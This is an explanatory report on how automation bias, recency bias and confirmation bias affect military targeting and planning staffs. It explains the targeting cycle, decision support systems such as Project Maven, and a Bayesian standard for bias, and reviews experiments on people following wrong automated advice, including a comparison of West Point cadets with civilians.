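# Automation Bias and Recency Bias in Military Targeting and Planning

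## What are these three biases, and where can they enter targeting and planning?

Automation bias, recency bias and confirmation bias are three systematic errors in how people weigh information. Automation bias means relying on an automated output instead of doing one's own checks, and so adopting its errors. Recency bias means giving the latest information more weight than it deserves as evidence. Confirmation bias means seeking, interpreting or remembering evidence in ways that support what one already believes. These biases affect civilians too, but they matter in a military headquarters because its staff spend much of the day judging reports about an enemy who hides and deceives, because they often do so in a hurry, and because software now produces or sorts many of those reports.

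Most of the risk arises in targeting and planning. In targeting, a staff chooses what to attack or otherwise affect, and with what means. In planning, it works out how the force will carry out its mission. In both, each section starts from the previous section's conclusions, so an early error can pass through several sections before anyone has a reason to recheck it.

### The biases in one invented case

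Suppose an intelligence cell must decide whether a walled compound houses an enemy command post. Recognition software has tagged it as one. Drone footage from the same morning shows children and laundry in the courtyard, and anyone in the cell could open it. An analyst forwards the compound as a command post without opening the footage.

That is automation bias, which *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) divides into two forms. The analyst made a commission error, which means acting on wrong automated advice despite available evidence that contradicts it. An omission error is missing a problem because the system raised no alert. For example, the cell makes an omission error if it misses a rocket launcher leaving by the back gate because the software fails to flag it and nobody was watching the gate, since everyone was relying on the software.

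Recency bias can affect the cell's judgment even without the software. For example, over four days the cell receives four reports of similar quality, all of which fit a family home. On the fifth evening, it receives an intercepted phone call that fits a command post. The call is no better as evidence than the earlier reports, but the cell reverses its assessment because of it. If the call had come on the first day, the cell would have settled on a home from the same five reports. Recency bias thus produces an order effect, a difference in final judgment caused only by the sequence in which the same evidence arrives.

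Confirmation bias could enter after the cell has briefed the commander that the compound is a command post. The cell might then ask the drone crew to look for guards and antennas but not children, and interpret a satellite dish as military equipment. A week later, its members might remember the phone call but not the laundry.

### The targeting cycle

The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) divides targeting into six phases, some of which can run at the same time. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) has nearly the same six.

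The cycle starts with the joint force commander, who commands forces from more than one military service. In phase 1, the commander sets objectives, priorities, and the criteria for identifying a target, and decides whether to delegate the authority to approve targets.

Most of the judging of evidence happens in phase 2, target development. Intelligence analysts and targeting specialists, or "targeteers", study the enemy as a set of systems. An air defense network, for example, includes radars, missile sites, airfields and the communications that connect them. The analysts look for the parts whose loss would matter most and open an electronic folder on each. Such an entity then moves through a series of lists, from nominated to candidate to validated, and the most important validated targets go onto a prioritized list for a given period. A separate no-strike list records places under legal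 protection, such as hospitals and schools.

A target folder can go through two checks, vetting and validation, before the target joins the list of validated targets. In vetting, intelligence agencies examine whether the target is what the folder describes. The Joint Chiefs of Staff make vetting optional. A commander asks for it where the risk of mischaracterization is high or where a site may also serve civilians, because vetting every target would overload the agencies. In validation, a board checks that the target fits the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. NATO leaves vetting to its member nations, but its definition of validation also covers the accuracy and credibility of the sources behind a target. The American arrangement saves effort, but a wrong label that nobody suspects is unlikely to be vetted and may appear to the validation board to be settled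 fact.

In phase 3, weapons specialists match weapons to targets, and trained staff estimate the likely harm to civilians. Phase 4 turns the commander's decision into tasks for particular forces. In phase 5, units plan and carry out the strikes, and they must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is no longer lawful. In phase 6, the staff assesses whether the strike worked and whether to strike again. Confirmation bias can clearly enter here, because the component that carried out the strike also assesses the result. Military lawyers advise throughout the process.

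All this describes deliberate targeting, which deals with targets known in advance. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that appear or move during current operations, usually within a 24-hour period. The same general standards apply, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff accept that a staff may know such a target in less detail before striking it. New reports are most valuable here, and staff have the least time to compare them with older ones.

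Militaries use software in nearly every phase of targeting. By 2018 American targeteers were searching databases for targets, assembling target folders through web services, and modeling how damage to a power grid would affect fuel production. The Joint Chiefs of Staff encouraged commanders to automate where they could, but warned them against "the temptation to rely on automation for targeting expertise". *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2024), Arthur Holland Michel's survey of such tools for the International Committee of the Red Cross, lists many others. Some recognize objects in imagery or infer from phone records who leads a group. Others predict a weapon's blast effects, produce a collateral damage score, or assign weapons to targets.

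### The planning process

Each target must serve the objectives set in the plan, and the intelligence directorate's estimate of what the enemy will do next feeds directly into the ranking of targets. A mistaken assumption in the plan can therefore affect the target list without appearing in any target's folder.

US Army staffs usually plan using the military decision-making process. Kuczynski (2023), in *Military Decision-Making Process*, describes it as a systematic way for commanders and staffs to apply critical and creative thinking to a problem, and observes that units do better when they have trained in it. The Army's field manual on the process is *Planning and Orders Production* (2022). The Lightning Press, a publisher of military handbooks, lists seven steps: receiving the mission, analyzing it, developing courses of action (candidate plans), analyzing them by war-gaming, comparing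 them, approving one, and producing orders.

During mission analysis, the staff works out what the higher headquarters wants, which facts are known, and which assumptions are needed to continue planning. The intelligence section describes the terrain and the enemy's likely actions. The planners then draft several courses of action and war-game each one, working through the enemy's probable reaction to every move and their own response. The staff scores the courses against criteria such as speed, risk and simplicity. The Army staff guide *ATP 5-0.2-1* includes an example decision matrix for this step. The staff then recommends one course, and the commander chooses.

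Bias can enter each planning step in a different way. Once an estimate of the enemy's intentions is written into mission analysis, planners in later steps can end up confirming it, because they war-game only against an enemy with those intentions. A striking report that arrives on the morning they compare courses of action can shift the scores more than a week of less striking reports did. The totals in the decision matrix also look precise, though the judgments entered in it may not be.

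Software can now supply an input to most of these steps. Tools plot impassable terrain and hidden approaches, propose courses of action, or estimate how long each would take and how many lives would be lost. They are attractive because they are fast. According to the ICRC survey, Rasch, Kott and Forbus reported in 2003 that one such tool cut a planning process from 16 hours to 20 minutes. A saving that large includes time planners would have spent reading the underlying reports.

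### What a decision support system produces

A decision support system is software that gathers data and offers analyses, rankings or recommendations to a person who decides. The simplest output is a detection, which marks an object at a location. A label also classifies the object, for example as an armored vehicle. A ranked list places that vehicle above or below other possible targets, and a draft plan proposes which aircraft should attack it and with which bomb. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, sort these systems by function into those that describe, predict or prescribe, and note that many do more than one.

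*AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, sketches how an advanced system might work. The system combines intercepted calls, satellite images and social media posts, and gives analysts a ranked list of targets, with a confidence level, sources and an estimate of civilian harm for each. An analyst picks a target and asks for strike options. When the target prepares to move, the analyst asks for options using only aircraft already overhead, and the system returns one with a larger blast radius and a revised estimate of civilian harm. Officers must then weigh the risk of the target escaping against the added danger to civilians.

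The further a system goes along this range, the more separate judgments it combines into one output. An analyst given a detection still has to decide what the object is and whether it matters, but a draft plan already includes those judgments. The ICRC warns that the user can be left deciding only whether to trust the system. The type of software also matters. A rule-based program, such as one that computes an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, gives the same answer to the same input, and a user can work out why. A machine-learning system derives its own rules from examples, and often neither the user nor the maker can explain a particular output.

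Project Maven is the best-known American example. The Department of Defense set it up in 2017 to help analysts with drone video. By 2019 the department had more than four million hours of this video, according to Nadibaidze and colleagues. Palantir built the Maven Smart System, which is now the US military's data-fusion and targeting platform.

This software is still a decision support system, because a person has to authorize what follows from its output. An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, selects and applies force to targets without human intervention. The boundary is less firm in engineering than in policy, since the same recognition software can serve in both kinds of system. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that the Pentagon's main directive on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not cover decision support. Psychology matters so much here because an error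 by a decision support system has to get past a person before it can reach the target, whereas an error by an autonomous weapon can reach it directly.

### The standard for calling something a bias

To say that someone gave a report too much weight is to assume that there is a right weight. Probability theory supplies one in Bayes' rule, which in its odds form reads:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

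The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. A ratio above 1 raises the odds of the hypothesis, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged, however vivid the evidence is.

If one in five compounds like this one in the district is a command post, the odds that this one is a command post start at 1 to 4. If the software tags 80 of every 100 command posts and 10 of every 100 ordinary homes, the likelihood ratio of a tag is 80/10, or 8. A tag therefore raises the odds to 8 to 4, or 2 to 1, so the compound is now probably a command post, with a probability of about 67 percent. A tired officer who is told that "the software catches 80 percent of them and rarely flags a home" might assume a much higher probability, because that description leaves out how much more common homes are.

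Next the analyst opens the footage and sees children in the courtyard. If children appear in the courtyards of 20 in 100 command posts and 80 in 100 homes, the ratio is 1/4, and the odds that the building is a command post fall from 2:1 to 1:2, a probability of about 33 percent. The order of the evidence doesn't change this result. Had the footage come first, it would have lowered the odds from 1:4 to 1:16, and the tag would then have raised them to 8:16, or 1:2.

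Each bias is a different way of getting this calculation wrong. An analyst who stops at the tag leaves out an available factor. One whose answer depends on whether the tag or the footage came last shows an order effect. An analyst who already believes there is a command post may explain the children away as the cook's, which amounts to changing the footage's ratio from 1/4 to 1 without evidence.

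Multiplying the ratios this way assumes that the reports are independent of each other, given what the compound actually is. If a second report only repeats the first one's source, its ratio is close to 1, and counting it in full is a separate error. A preference for recent news is not always a bias. A report on the position of a mobile launcher may be worthless by evening, while one on a bridge stays accurate for months, so a rational staff will discount an older report on the launcher but hardly discount one on the bridge. An experimenter can set the ratios in advance and measure how far people stray from the right answer. Outside the laboratory, staffs seldom know the ratios, and an investigator reviewing a real strike usually has to argue about what they were.

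A similar standard applies to reliance on software. Suppose a system classifies 90 of 100 objects correctly, while an officer working alone classifies 80 correctly and cannot tell which of the system's answers are wrong. By following the system every time, the officer makes 10 mistakes instead of 20. This is good judgment, and overruling the system on a hunch would be algorithm aversion, which means rejecting automated advice that is right or better than one's own judgment. Bias against automation can also do harm, as it did in one of the cases Kahn and colleagues describe.

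But suppose two minutes with the drone footage would have exposed six of the system's ten mistakes. The relevant comparison is then between the system alone and the system plus that check, and an officer who has time for the check but skips it has fallen short, however good the software is. How much checking is worthwhile depends on the consequences of a mistake, and mistaking a home for a command post has different consequences from missing a command post. In the ICRC's view, commanders must also assess all the information available to them, and relying solely on one system's output for a legal assessment is unlikely to satisfy that duty. A staff could therefore follow an excellent system, judge the probabilities correctly, and still fail to meet its legal obligation.

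A single bad outcome therefore does not prove a bias. An officer who sensibly follows the 90-percent system will act on a wrong answer ten times in a hundred, and each of those errors, seen alone, will look like blind trust. To show automation bias, investigators need to know how the same people would have judged the same cases without the system, or at least what contrary evidence they had available but did not use. To show recency bias, they need to know how those people would have judged the same evidence in a different order. Experimenters can make these comparisons, but after a real strike investigators normally have only the record of what the staff had in front of them, and hindsight makes the contrary evidence in that record look clearer than it was.

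## Why do people accept a wrong automated recommendation?

Psychologists have proposed several causes of automation bias. People may rely on a machine to save effort, believe its analysis is better than their own, share responsibility with it, or stop attending to the data behind its output. Much of the early evidence comes from flight simulators, because commercial cockpits already relied heavily on automation in the 1990s. Simulators also let researchers compare how people perform the same task with and without an automated aid, which is seldom possible in a real strike.

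### How each cause would work

An analyst may forward a compound that software has tagged as a command post without opening the drone footage. The simplest explanation is that this saves effort. At first the analyst checks each tag against the footage. Because the two nearly always agree and reading the tag is much faster, the analyst gradually stops checking. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) calls this the cognitive-heuristic account. It assumes that people spend as little mental effort on a decision as they can, and it doesn't require the analyst to think the software is especially clever.

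A different analyst might open the footage, see the children, and forward the compound anyway, reasoning that the software has compared thousands of signals and must have detected something people miss. Jovchevski and colleagues call this the overtrust account, because the analyst trusts the system more than its performance warrants. A good reputation or a run of good results can produce such trust. As evidence, they cite an experiment in which Dzindolet and colleagues (2002) asked people to predict how well an automated system would do compared with a human assistant.

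The two analysts make the same commission error, but Jovchevski and colleagues call the bias weak when a person never consults the contrary evidence, and strong when a person knows of it and follows the machine anyway. Putting the footage on the same screen as the tag might help the analyst who never looked at it, but would do little for the one who saw it and still deferred to the machine.

Sharing responsibility with an automated aid may also lead people to accept its wrong recommendations. People often try less hard when others share a task, which psychologists call social loafing. In an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski (1989), described in Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, people had to detect brief flashes on a screen. They made more than twice as many errors in three-person groups as they did alone. An aid that also monitors the screen could have a similar effect if its user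 comes to regard monitoring as the aid's job.

*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) brings these ideas together by treating complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of the same attentional process. Complacency, in this literature, means monitoring an automated system less closely than the task requires. A person's attitudes, the workload and the system's record together determine how much attention the person gives the underlying data. While nothing goes wrong, that attention declines, and each uneventful hour makes the decline seem safe. Whether the lapse leads to an omission error or a commission error depends on how the system then fails. People can also miss contrary evidence while looking straight at it, so a log showing that an analyst opened the footage doesn't prove that the analyst took it in.

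### The same task with and without an aid

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the best-known test in 1999, and Skitka's report to NASA gives detailed figures. Eighty undergraduates each sat alone at a simplified flight simulator. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, watched a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Over eight trials, 100 events required attention. Half the students also had an automated monitoring aid that announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters told them that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and the map were always accurate.

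The aid failed to announce six events. Students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of them, or about 41 percent, while students without it missed an average of 0.18. On six other occasions, the aid recommended an action that the instruments contradicted. Students followed this wrong advice an average of 3.92 times, or about 65 percent of the time. Nearly a quarter of them followed it all six times, and only one student never followed it.

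Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) said the gap should set off "alarm bells" about cockpit design. Overall, though, the aid improved performance. Students with it responded correctly to 88.67 of 100 events on average, against 83.68 for those without it. They each gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events where the aid was right, and about 6 fewer on the 12 where it was silent or wrong. If each of those 12 had mattered twice as much as an ordinary event, the loss would have outweighed the gain. Targeting staffs often face such unequal stakes, since striking a home is worse than being slow to find a launcher, and an average accuracy score will hide the difference.

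Students in the experiment thought the aid's directives were right about 82 percent of the time, although the true figure was 94 percent. Yet they followed most of its bad advice, which is hard to explain by an exaggerated opinion of the machine. Those who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more errors of both kinds, and the correlation with commission errors was fairly strong, at 0.66. Believing that the aid made their responses more accurate also correlated with commission errors, at 0.59. But these correlations come from 39 students who answered the questions after the task. Some may have been explaining errors they already suspected, so the correlations can't show whether the beliefs came before the errors.

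Skitka then tried to distinguish failing to look at conflicting information from looking at it and discounting it. In a written scenario, 70 students imagined flying a twin-engine aircraft. The computer reported a fire in engine 1 and recommended shutting it down, while the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. Skitka told the students how reliable each source was, varied those figures across 18 choices, and scored each choice +1 for following the computer and −1 for following the gauges. The average was 0.01, so the students as a group had no preference for the computer, and they generally followed whichever source was more reliable. Another 69 students faced a similar choice about an overheating car, in which the computer sometimes advised them to do nothing, and they averaged −0.01.

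Skitka concluded that the students in the simulator acted before looking at the gauges, rather than weighing the readings and dismissing them. This fits the effort account well, since the bias disappeared when the contrary evidence took no effort to obtain. But a scenario that presents both sources to the reader, with their reliability in figures, is very different from a busy screen. The average for the engine scenario also hides a consistent split, with some students leaning toward the computer and others toward the gauges. In laboratory work on automated fault diagnosis, some people followed wrong advice even after opening the readings that contradicted it. Failing to look is probably the more common cause of commission errors, but it is not the only one.

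### Professional pilots and engine fires

Pilots make similar errors to the students, so a lack of flying experience alone probably does not explain them. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 1992 simulator study by Mosier and others in which an engine caught fire and a checklist wrongly advised the crew to shut down the other engine. Pilots were three times as likely to follow this advice from an automated checklist (75 percent) as from a traditional one (25 percent).

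In 1998, Mosier, Skitka, Heers and a colleague tested 25 professional pilots in a simulated airliner with a modern automated cockpit. Some of the automation failed without any alert, for example by not carrying out a change that the pilot had entered, and the pilots overlooked slightly more than half of these failures. In another event, a message falsely warned of an engine fire while the engine's other indicators were normal, and the pilots who received it shut the engine down. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, the more experienced pilots in this study were more prone to omission errors, such as overlooking the failures that triggered no alert.

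Afterwards, pilots tended to "remember" cues that had never appeared but would have accompanied a real fire. When a strike is being reconstructed, an analyst may likewise sincerely but wrongly report having seen guards at the gate, because a command post would normally have guards. An investigator who relies on that memory will conclude that the analyst checked.

The researchers had also told some of the pilots that they would have to account for their performance, but this made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever they had been told, did double-check the automation more often and make fewer errors. This only partly supports the responsibility account, because conscientious pilots may both feel accountable and check more, without one causing the other.

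In another of Skitka's experiments, 144 students did the flight-monitoring task alone or in pairs, and the pairs made about as many errors of both kinds as the individuals did. A second signature on a target folder may therefore add little protection against error if both people are reading the same recommendation.

### Displaying information and recommending an action

A cockpit warning is a fairly simple output, whereas targeting software may rank options or choose one. *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, 2007) tested this difference. In its "sensor-to-shooter" simulation, eighteen people worked under time pressure to match enemy targets with friendly units that could engage them. One aid only organized the relevant information, while three others supported the decision itself by prioritizing or selecting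 options. The aids were set to be right either 60 or 80 percent of the time.

When the aids were right, people decided faster than they did unaided. When an aid in the 80 percent group was wrong, accuracy fell further with the versions that supported the decision than with the one that only organized information. In the 60 percent group, errors by either type of aid reduced performance. Plausibly, people had learned to rely on the better recommendations and had stopped examining the data they could have used to work out the answer. The study had only 18 participants, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain, but Rovira and colleagues concluded from it that designers who can't guarantee fully reliable decision automation should give users information support, or at least a way to inspect the raw data.

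The US Navy had to decide whether software should recommend which Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that operators can redirect in flight, to divert to a new target. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain consider this question for a planned system in which one strike could involve 128 missiles, some of them circling until a new target appeared. A controller would then have to choose which missile to divert, and each diversion would leave that missile's original target uncovered.

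The researchers tested 64 engineering students on a paper mock-up of the screen, after excluding six who did poorly on a qualifying quiz. The mock-up was a grid with missiles down the side and targets along the top, and it showed how much time remained to redirect each missile. Every student solved one problem with the plain grid and one with added circles that ranked three candidate missiles. Half of the students received a briefing that included intelligence the ranking algorithm could not take into account and that made its top choice wrong.

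Students decided significantly faster with the recommendation, but they were not significantly more accurate (p = .222). Those who had the recommendation gave significantly worse answers when it was wrong (p = .024), and they took no longer. If many of them had noticed a conflict between the briefing and the circles and stopped to resolve it, they should have taken longer. The evidence is limited because students with a wrong recommendation also had an extra piece of intelligence to work into their answer, so they may have done worse partly because the problem was harder. Cummings and Guerlain also say that their test does not establish cause and effect.

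They removed the ranking from the next prototype anyway. Software would still find the missiles with enough fuel and the correct warhead, because searching 128 missiles by hand would overwhelm a controller and the search rules are clear. The controller would then choose among them without a recommendation. They reasoned that the best choice depends on facts the algorithm may not have, such as an intelligence warning that another target will soon appear or a fault in one missile's communications. Errors are still possible with this design, because a controller is unlikely to ask about a missile that the filter has wrongly removed.

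Aviation research provides similar evidence. Sarter and Schroeder (2001), whose work Cummings and Guerlain discuss, studied pilots dealing with in-flight icing. Pilots with accurate advice did better than pilots with no aid, and pilots with wrong advice did worse. Sarter and Schroeder recommended showing pilots the aircraft's condition rather than telling them what to do, unless the aid is perfectly reliable. A targeting staff given information instead of recommendations would need more time to decide, and saving time may be why it wanted the software. A ranked list that saves ten minutes is valuable against a launcher that will move in fifteen, but much less so against a bunker that has stood in the same place for years.

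### Why a more reliable aid can hide its errors better

People gradually check an automated system less if it is seldom wrong, because most of their checks find nothing. The consistency of the system's reliability seems to matter as well as its average level. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) found that people caught far fewer failures of an automated monitor when its reliability stayed constant than when it rose and fell, even though the changes gave them no warning of any particular failure.

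Accepting a wrong recommendation can be partly the result of sound reasoning. Suppose a reviewer notices something in the footage that is eight times as likely if the recommendation is wrong as if it is right. If 5 percent of the system's recommendations are wrong, the odds of an error rise from 1:19 to 8:19, a probability of about 30 percent. If only 1 percent are wrong, the same observation raises the odds from 1:99 to 8:99, or about 7 percent. The reviewer is therefore right to require stronger evidence before overruling the more accurate system. But a reviewer who expects to find nothing may stop looking for evidence strong enough to settle the matter, such as a school sign on the gate.

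The table uses invented figures to show how the two effects can combine. Each row gives the number of recommendations, the share that are wrong, and the share of the wrong ones that reviewers accept.

| Recommendations | Wrong | Wrong ones accepted | Errors that pass | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5% (50) | 60% | 30 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 1% (10) | 90% | 9 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 4% (40) | 90% | 36 | 4 |
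| 4,000 | 1% (40) | 90% | 36 | 4 |

Moving from the first system to the second reduces the errors that get past reviewers from 30 to 9 per thousand recommendations, even though reviewers now accept nine in ten wrong recommendations instead of six in ten. Better software is worth having even if it makes its users less watchful. But a commander who still considers the reviewers a strong safeguard is mistaken, because they now catch only one error per thousand recommendations.

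The improvement also has to be large. In the third row, the system is only slightly better than the first one, but its users relax just as much, so more errors pass than before. In the last row, the staff has the excellent system but uses its speed to process four times as many recommendations, with the same result. A staff that judges software only by its error rate would miss both problems.

### Workload and time pressure

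The attention account predicts more bias when people are busy, and early research supported it. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found that people missed the monitor's failures when they had other tasks at the same time, but not when monitoring was their only task. However, according to Jovchevski and colleagues, a later review by Lyell and Coiera (2017) found automation bias in single-task work too, including cancer detection on scans and the computer-assisted reading of heart traces. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' use of AI, cites the same review's suggestion that the difficulty of verifying an output may itself cause the bias. If so, an intelligence analyst with one task and plenty of time could still accept a wrong label if checking it means requesting imagery from another agency.

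Results on time pressure also conflict, and *Stuck on Suggestions* concludes that the effect may depend on the task. A deadline can push people toward the machine's answer, but it can also make them rely on their own first impression, especially if the machine's output takes time to read. It would therefore be wrong to assume that dynamic targeting always produces more automation bias than deliberate targeting. However, time pressure does reduce the number of checks people can make, which is a risk even when it doesn't increase automation bias.

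If a staff has no realistic chance to check a recommendation, accepting a wrong one may not be automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that errors caused by an unreasonable workload can fall outside the concept even when contrary evidence exists. If an officer must approve a target every twenty seconds, whoever set that pace, not the officer, chose to rely on the machine instead of checking. Training the officer to be more skeptical would not change the pace.

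### When is it rational not to check?

Moray and Inagaki (2000) argued in *Attention and Complacency* that a person who monitors a highly reliable system should check it only occasionally, and will sometimes miss a failure as a result. To prove complacency, a researcher would therefore have to show that the person checked less often than the best possible strategy required, not just that they missed a failure.

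The argument is sound as far as it goes. At two minutes each, as in the earlier example, checking 1,000 recommendations takes about 33 hours and exposes six in ten of the system's mistakes. If 5 percent of the recommendations are wrong, the checks expose 30 mistakes, or one for a little over an hour of work. If 1 percent are wrong, they expose 6, or one for about five and a half hours of work. Spending that long to find one mistake may be a poor use of an analyst's time when the system forecasts fuel consumption, but it is worthwhile when the system lists buildings to bomb, because finding the mistake can spare a home.

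The effort of checking also explains much of the experimental evidence. Skitka's students lost their preference for the computer when both sources were already in front of them. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people corrected an AI system's errors less often when the correction took effort. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of AI models that audit software, notes that explanations reduce people's over-reliance when verifying the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone, but can increase it in other conditions.

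The effort of checking can explain why people rarely check, but it does not always justify checking so little. In the flight-monitoring experiment, a check took only a glance at another part of the same screen. If students with the aid had skipped the gauges to save attention for the joystick, they should have tracked the target better than students without it, but they did not. They also reported the same effort and difficulty. Neglecting the gauges therefore gave them little measurable benefit. The students were working for course credit, though, and may have been content with the good overall score the aid gave them.

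In a headquarters, the reviewer has to make the effort to check a recommendation, but most of the harm from a mistake falls on the people in the targeted building. A reviewer who weighs only personal effort against personal risk will therefore check too little, even if that choice is rational for the reviewer.

The argument also depends on the reviewer knowing how often the system is wrong. In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the aid's error rate. In war, the enemy changes its vehicles, hides among civilians and sets out decoys, so software that was right 99 percent of the time in one district may do much worse in the next. Suppose the error rate rises from 1 to 4 percent while reviewers continue to accept nine errors in ten. For every thousand recommendations, the number of errors they catch rises from one to four, which is easy to put down to chance, while the number they accept rises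 from 9 to 36. A staff that does little checking because its system is reliable needs another way to find out when the system is no longer reliable, such as a full review of a random sample.

### Does the effect hold with current AI?

The aids in the classic experiments were simple programs that issued short messages. Current systems recognize objects in images and write fluent text, and they are right far more often on many tasks. Bengio and colleagues report that automation bias nevertheless persists with newer AI tools. It also appears in medical studies. Jovchevski and colleagues cite Dratsch and colleagues (2023), who found that wrong AI suggestions made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms. The less experienced radiologists in the study were more likely to follow the AI.

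Estimates of automation bias vary greatly, partly because studies measure it differently. The students in the flight-monitoring experiment followed about 65 percent of the wrong directives. In an experiment on identification with AI advice, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found automation bias of 9.0 percent in the general public and 3.9 percent among West Point cadets. The two experiments are not directly comparable, because participants in the later one first made their own identification, and the researchers counted a case only if someone then switched to the AI's wrong answer. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes a similar measure, which counts the correct human judgments that a system's wrong output overturns. Such measures are cleaner because they exclude errors that people would have made anyway, but they miss people who never form an independent view, as may happen when an analyst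 first sees a compound that is already labeled.

Unlike a cockpit warning, a fluent paragraph explaining why a compound is a command post can read like the result of the check that the analyst was supposed to make. *Trusting the Tool* cites recent research on office work with language models, in which people given fluent assistance felt strongly that they had understood the material but learned the least. The paragraph may refer to real reports and still omit the footage of the children. The analyst can find this out only by opening the folder and comparing it with the paragraph, which seems less necessary when the paragraph is well written.

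Algorithm aversion also occurs, especially after people have seen a system make a mistake. Jovchevski and colleagues treat it as evidence that people can trust a system too little as well as too much. In Skitka's study, some students favored the computer and others favored the gauges, which suggests that both tendencies can exist within one group. A staff's average rate of agreement with a system may therefore look reasonable even when one officer approves nearly everything and another overrules the system on a hunch.

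## Do military personnel over-trust automated advice more than civilians?

The most direct comparison so far suggests that they do not. In an experiment at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as civilians of about the same age. In other experiments, military participants ignored software or preferred a human source. But much of this evidence comes from cadets, and all of it from surveys or simulated decisions rather than staff working through a real target list.

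There were good reasons to expect military personnel to over-trust automated advice more than civilians do. Militaries adopt decision support systems partly to shorten the time between detecting a target and striking it, and officers under time pressure may leave more of the judgment to the machine. Officers who know how easily people make mistakes in a fast battle may also expect too much of a system advertised as accurate, especially if they lack the technical training to recognize its limits.

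The rival prediction is that military personnel over-trust automated advice less than civilians do, because of their training and responsibility. West Point cadets learn about military technology and decision-making whatever subject they study. They also expect to use automated systems in combat, where their mistakes could kill people, so they have more reason than most civilians to learn when a system fails. High stakes could even make soldiers too reluctant to rely on machines, a bias known as algorithm aversion.

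### Knowledge of AI and willingness to follow it

People's knowledge of AI seems to affect how readily they follow it, but reliance does not consistently rise or fall as knowledge increases. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each person used a guide to features such as wing and tail shape to judge whether a pictured airplane belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's.

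Participants did five practice rounds with feedback and then ten test rounds, in which they had 10 or 7 seconds to look at a partly hidden airplane. In most test rounds, they gave an answer, received a recommendation from a supposed AI algorithm or human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was right. They also described its source either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still going through it.

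Horowitz and Kahn combined each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it into one index. They estimated that people at the bottom of the index switched answers after AI advice 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent in the middle and 16 percent at the top. They compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. The estimate for the top is uncertain because few participants knew much about AI, and only 25 answered both factual questions correctly.

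Some switches corrected a mistake, and AI background also seems to have helped people use the advice well. Among those who did badly in the practice rounds, the share of switches that corrected an error instead of creating one rose from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent as their AI background increased. People who were better at the task also switched less often. Those who got every practice round right switched 18 percent of the time after AI advice, compared with more than 25 percent for those who got none right.

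### Cadets and young civilians

Lauren Kahn, Michael Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin repeated the airplane experiment at West Point in May 2025 and report the results in *What is Human in Judgment?*. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the survey for a tiny amount of course credit. The researchers compared these cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

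The researchers measured automation bias only in the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the guide. The rate was significantly lower for cadets (3.9 percent) than for civilians (9.0 percent). The researchers had also predicted that cadets would reject correct advice less often than civilians, but the rates were almost identical, at 44.4 and 45.1 percent.

These percentages understate how often cadets followed wrong advice when they received it, because they appear to be shares of all easy trials with AI advice, right or wrong. Each cadet had five easy rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions included AI advice, so 236 cadets should have produced about 524 such trials, close to the 516 the researchers counted. By design, about half of the advice was right, so only about half of these trials included wrong advice. The table assumes this split.

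| | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Easy trials with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice | 143 | 20 |
| As a share of all these trials | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| As a share of trials with wrong advice (approximate) | 18% | 8% |
| Kept the first answer after correct advice | 718 | 229 |
| As a share of all these trials | 45.1% | 44.4% |
| As a share of trials with correct advice (approximate) | 90% | 89% |

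The researchers also ran a regression on 870 trials with wrong advice, and the results are close to those in the table. After adjusting for practice scores, age, sex, AI background and attitudes to AI, they estimated that cadets followed wrong advice 8.3 percent of the time (95 percent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and civilians 18.2 percent of the time (15.0 to 21.3). The better estimate of how often a wrong recommendation would mislead a cadet is therefore about 8 percent, not 3.9 percent.

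### Did training make the difference?

The study gives little support to the idea that West Point's teaching on AI explains the gap, although Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) credited that teaching. The researchers did not assign anyone to receive training, and they say they cannot prove it was the cause. In their regression, people's AI background did not significantly predict whether they followed wrong advice. This does not rule out an effect, because a regression that fits a straight line can miss an effect that rises and then falls as AI knowledge increases.

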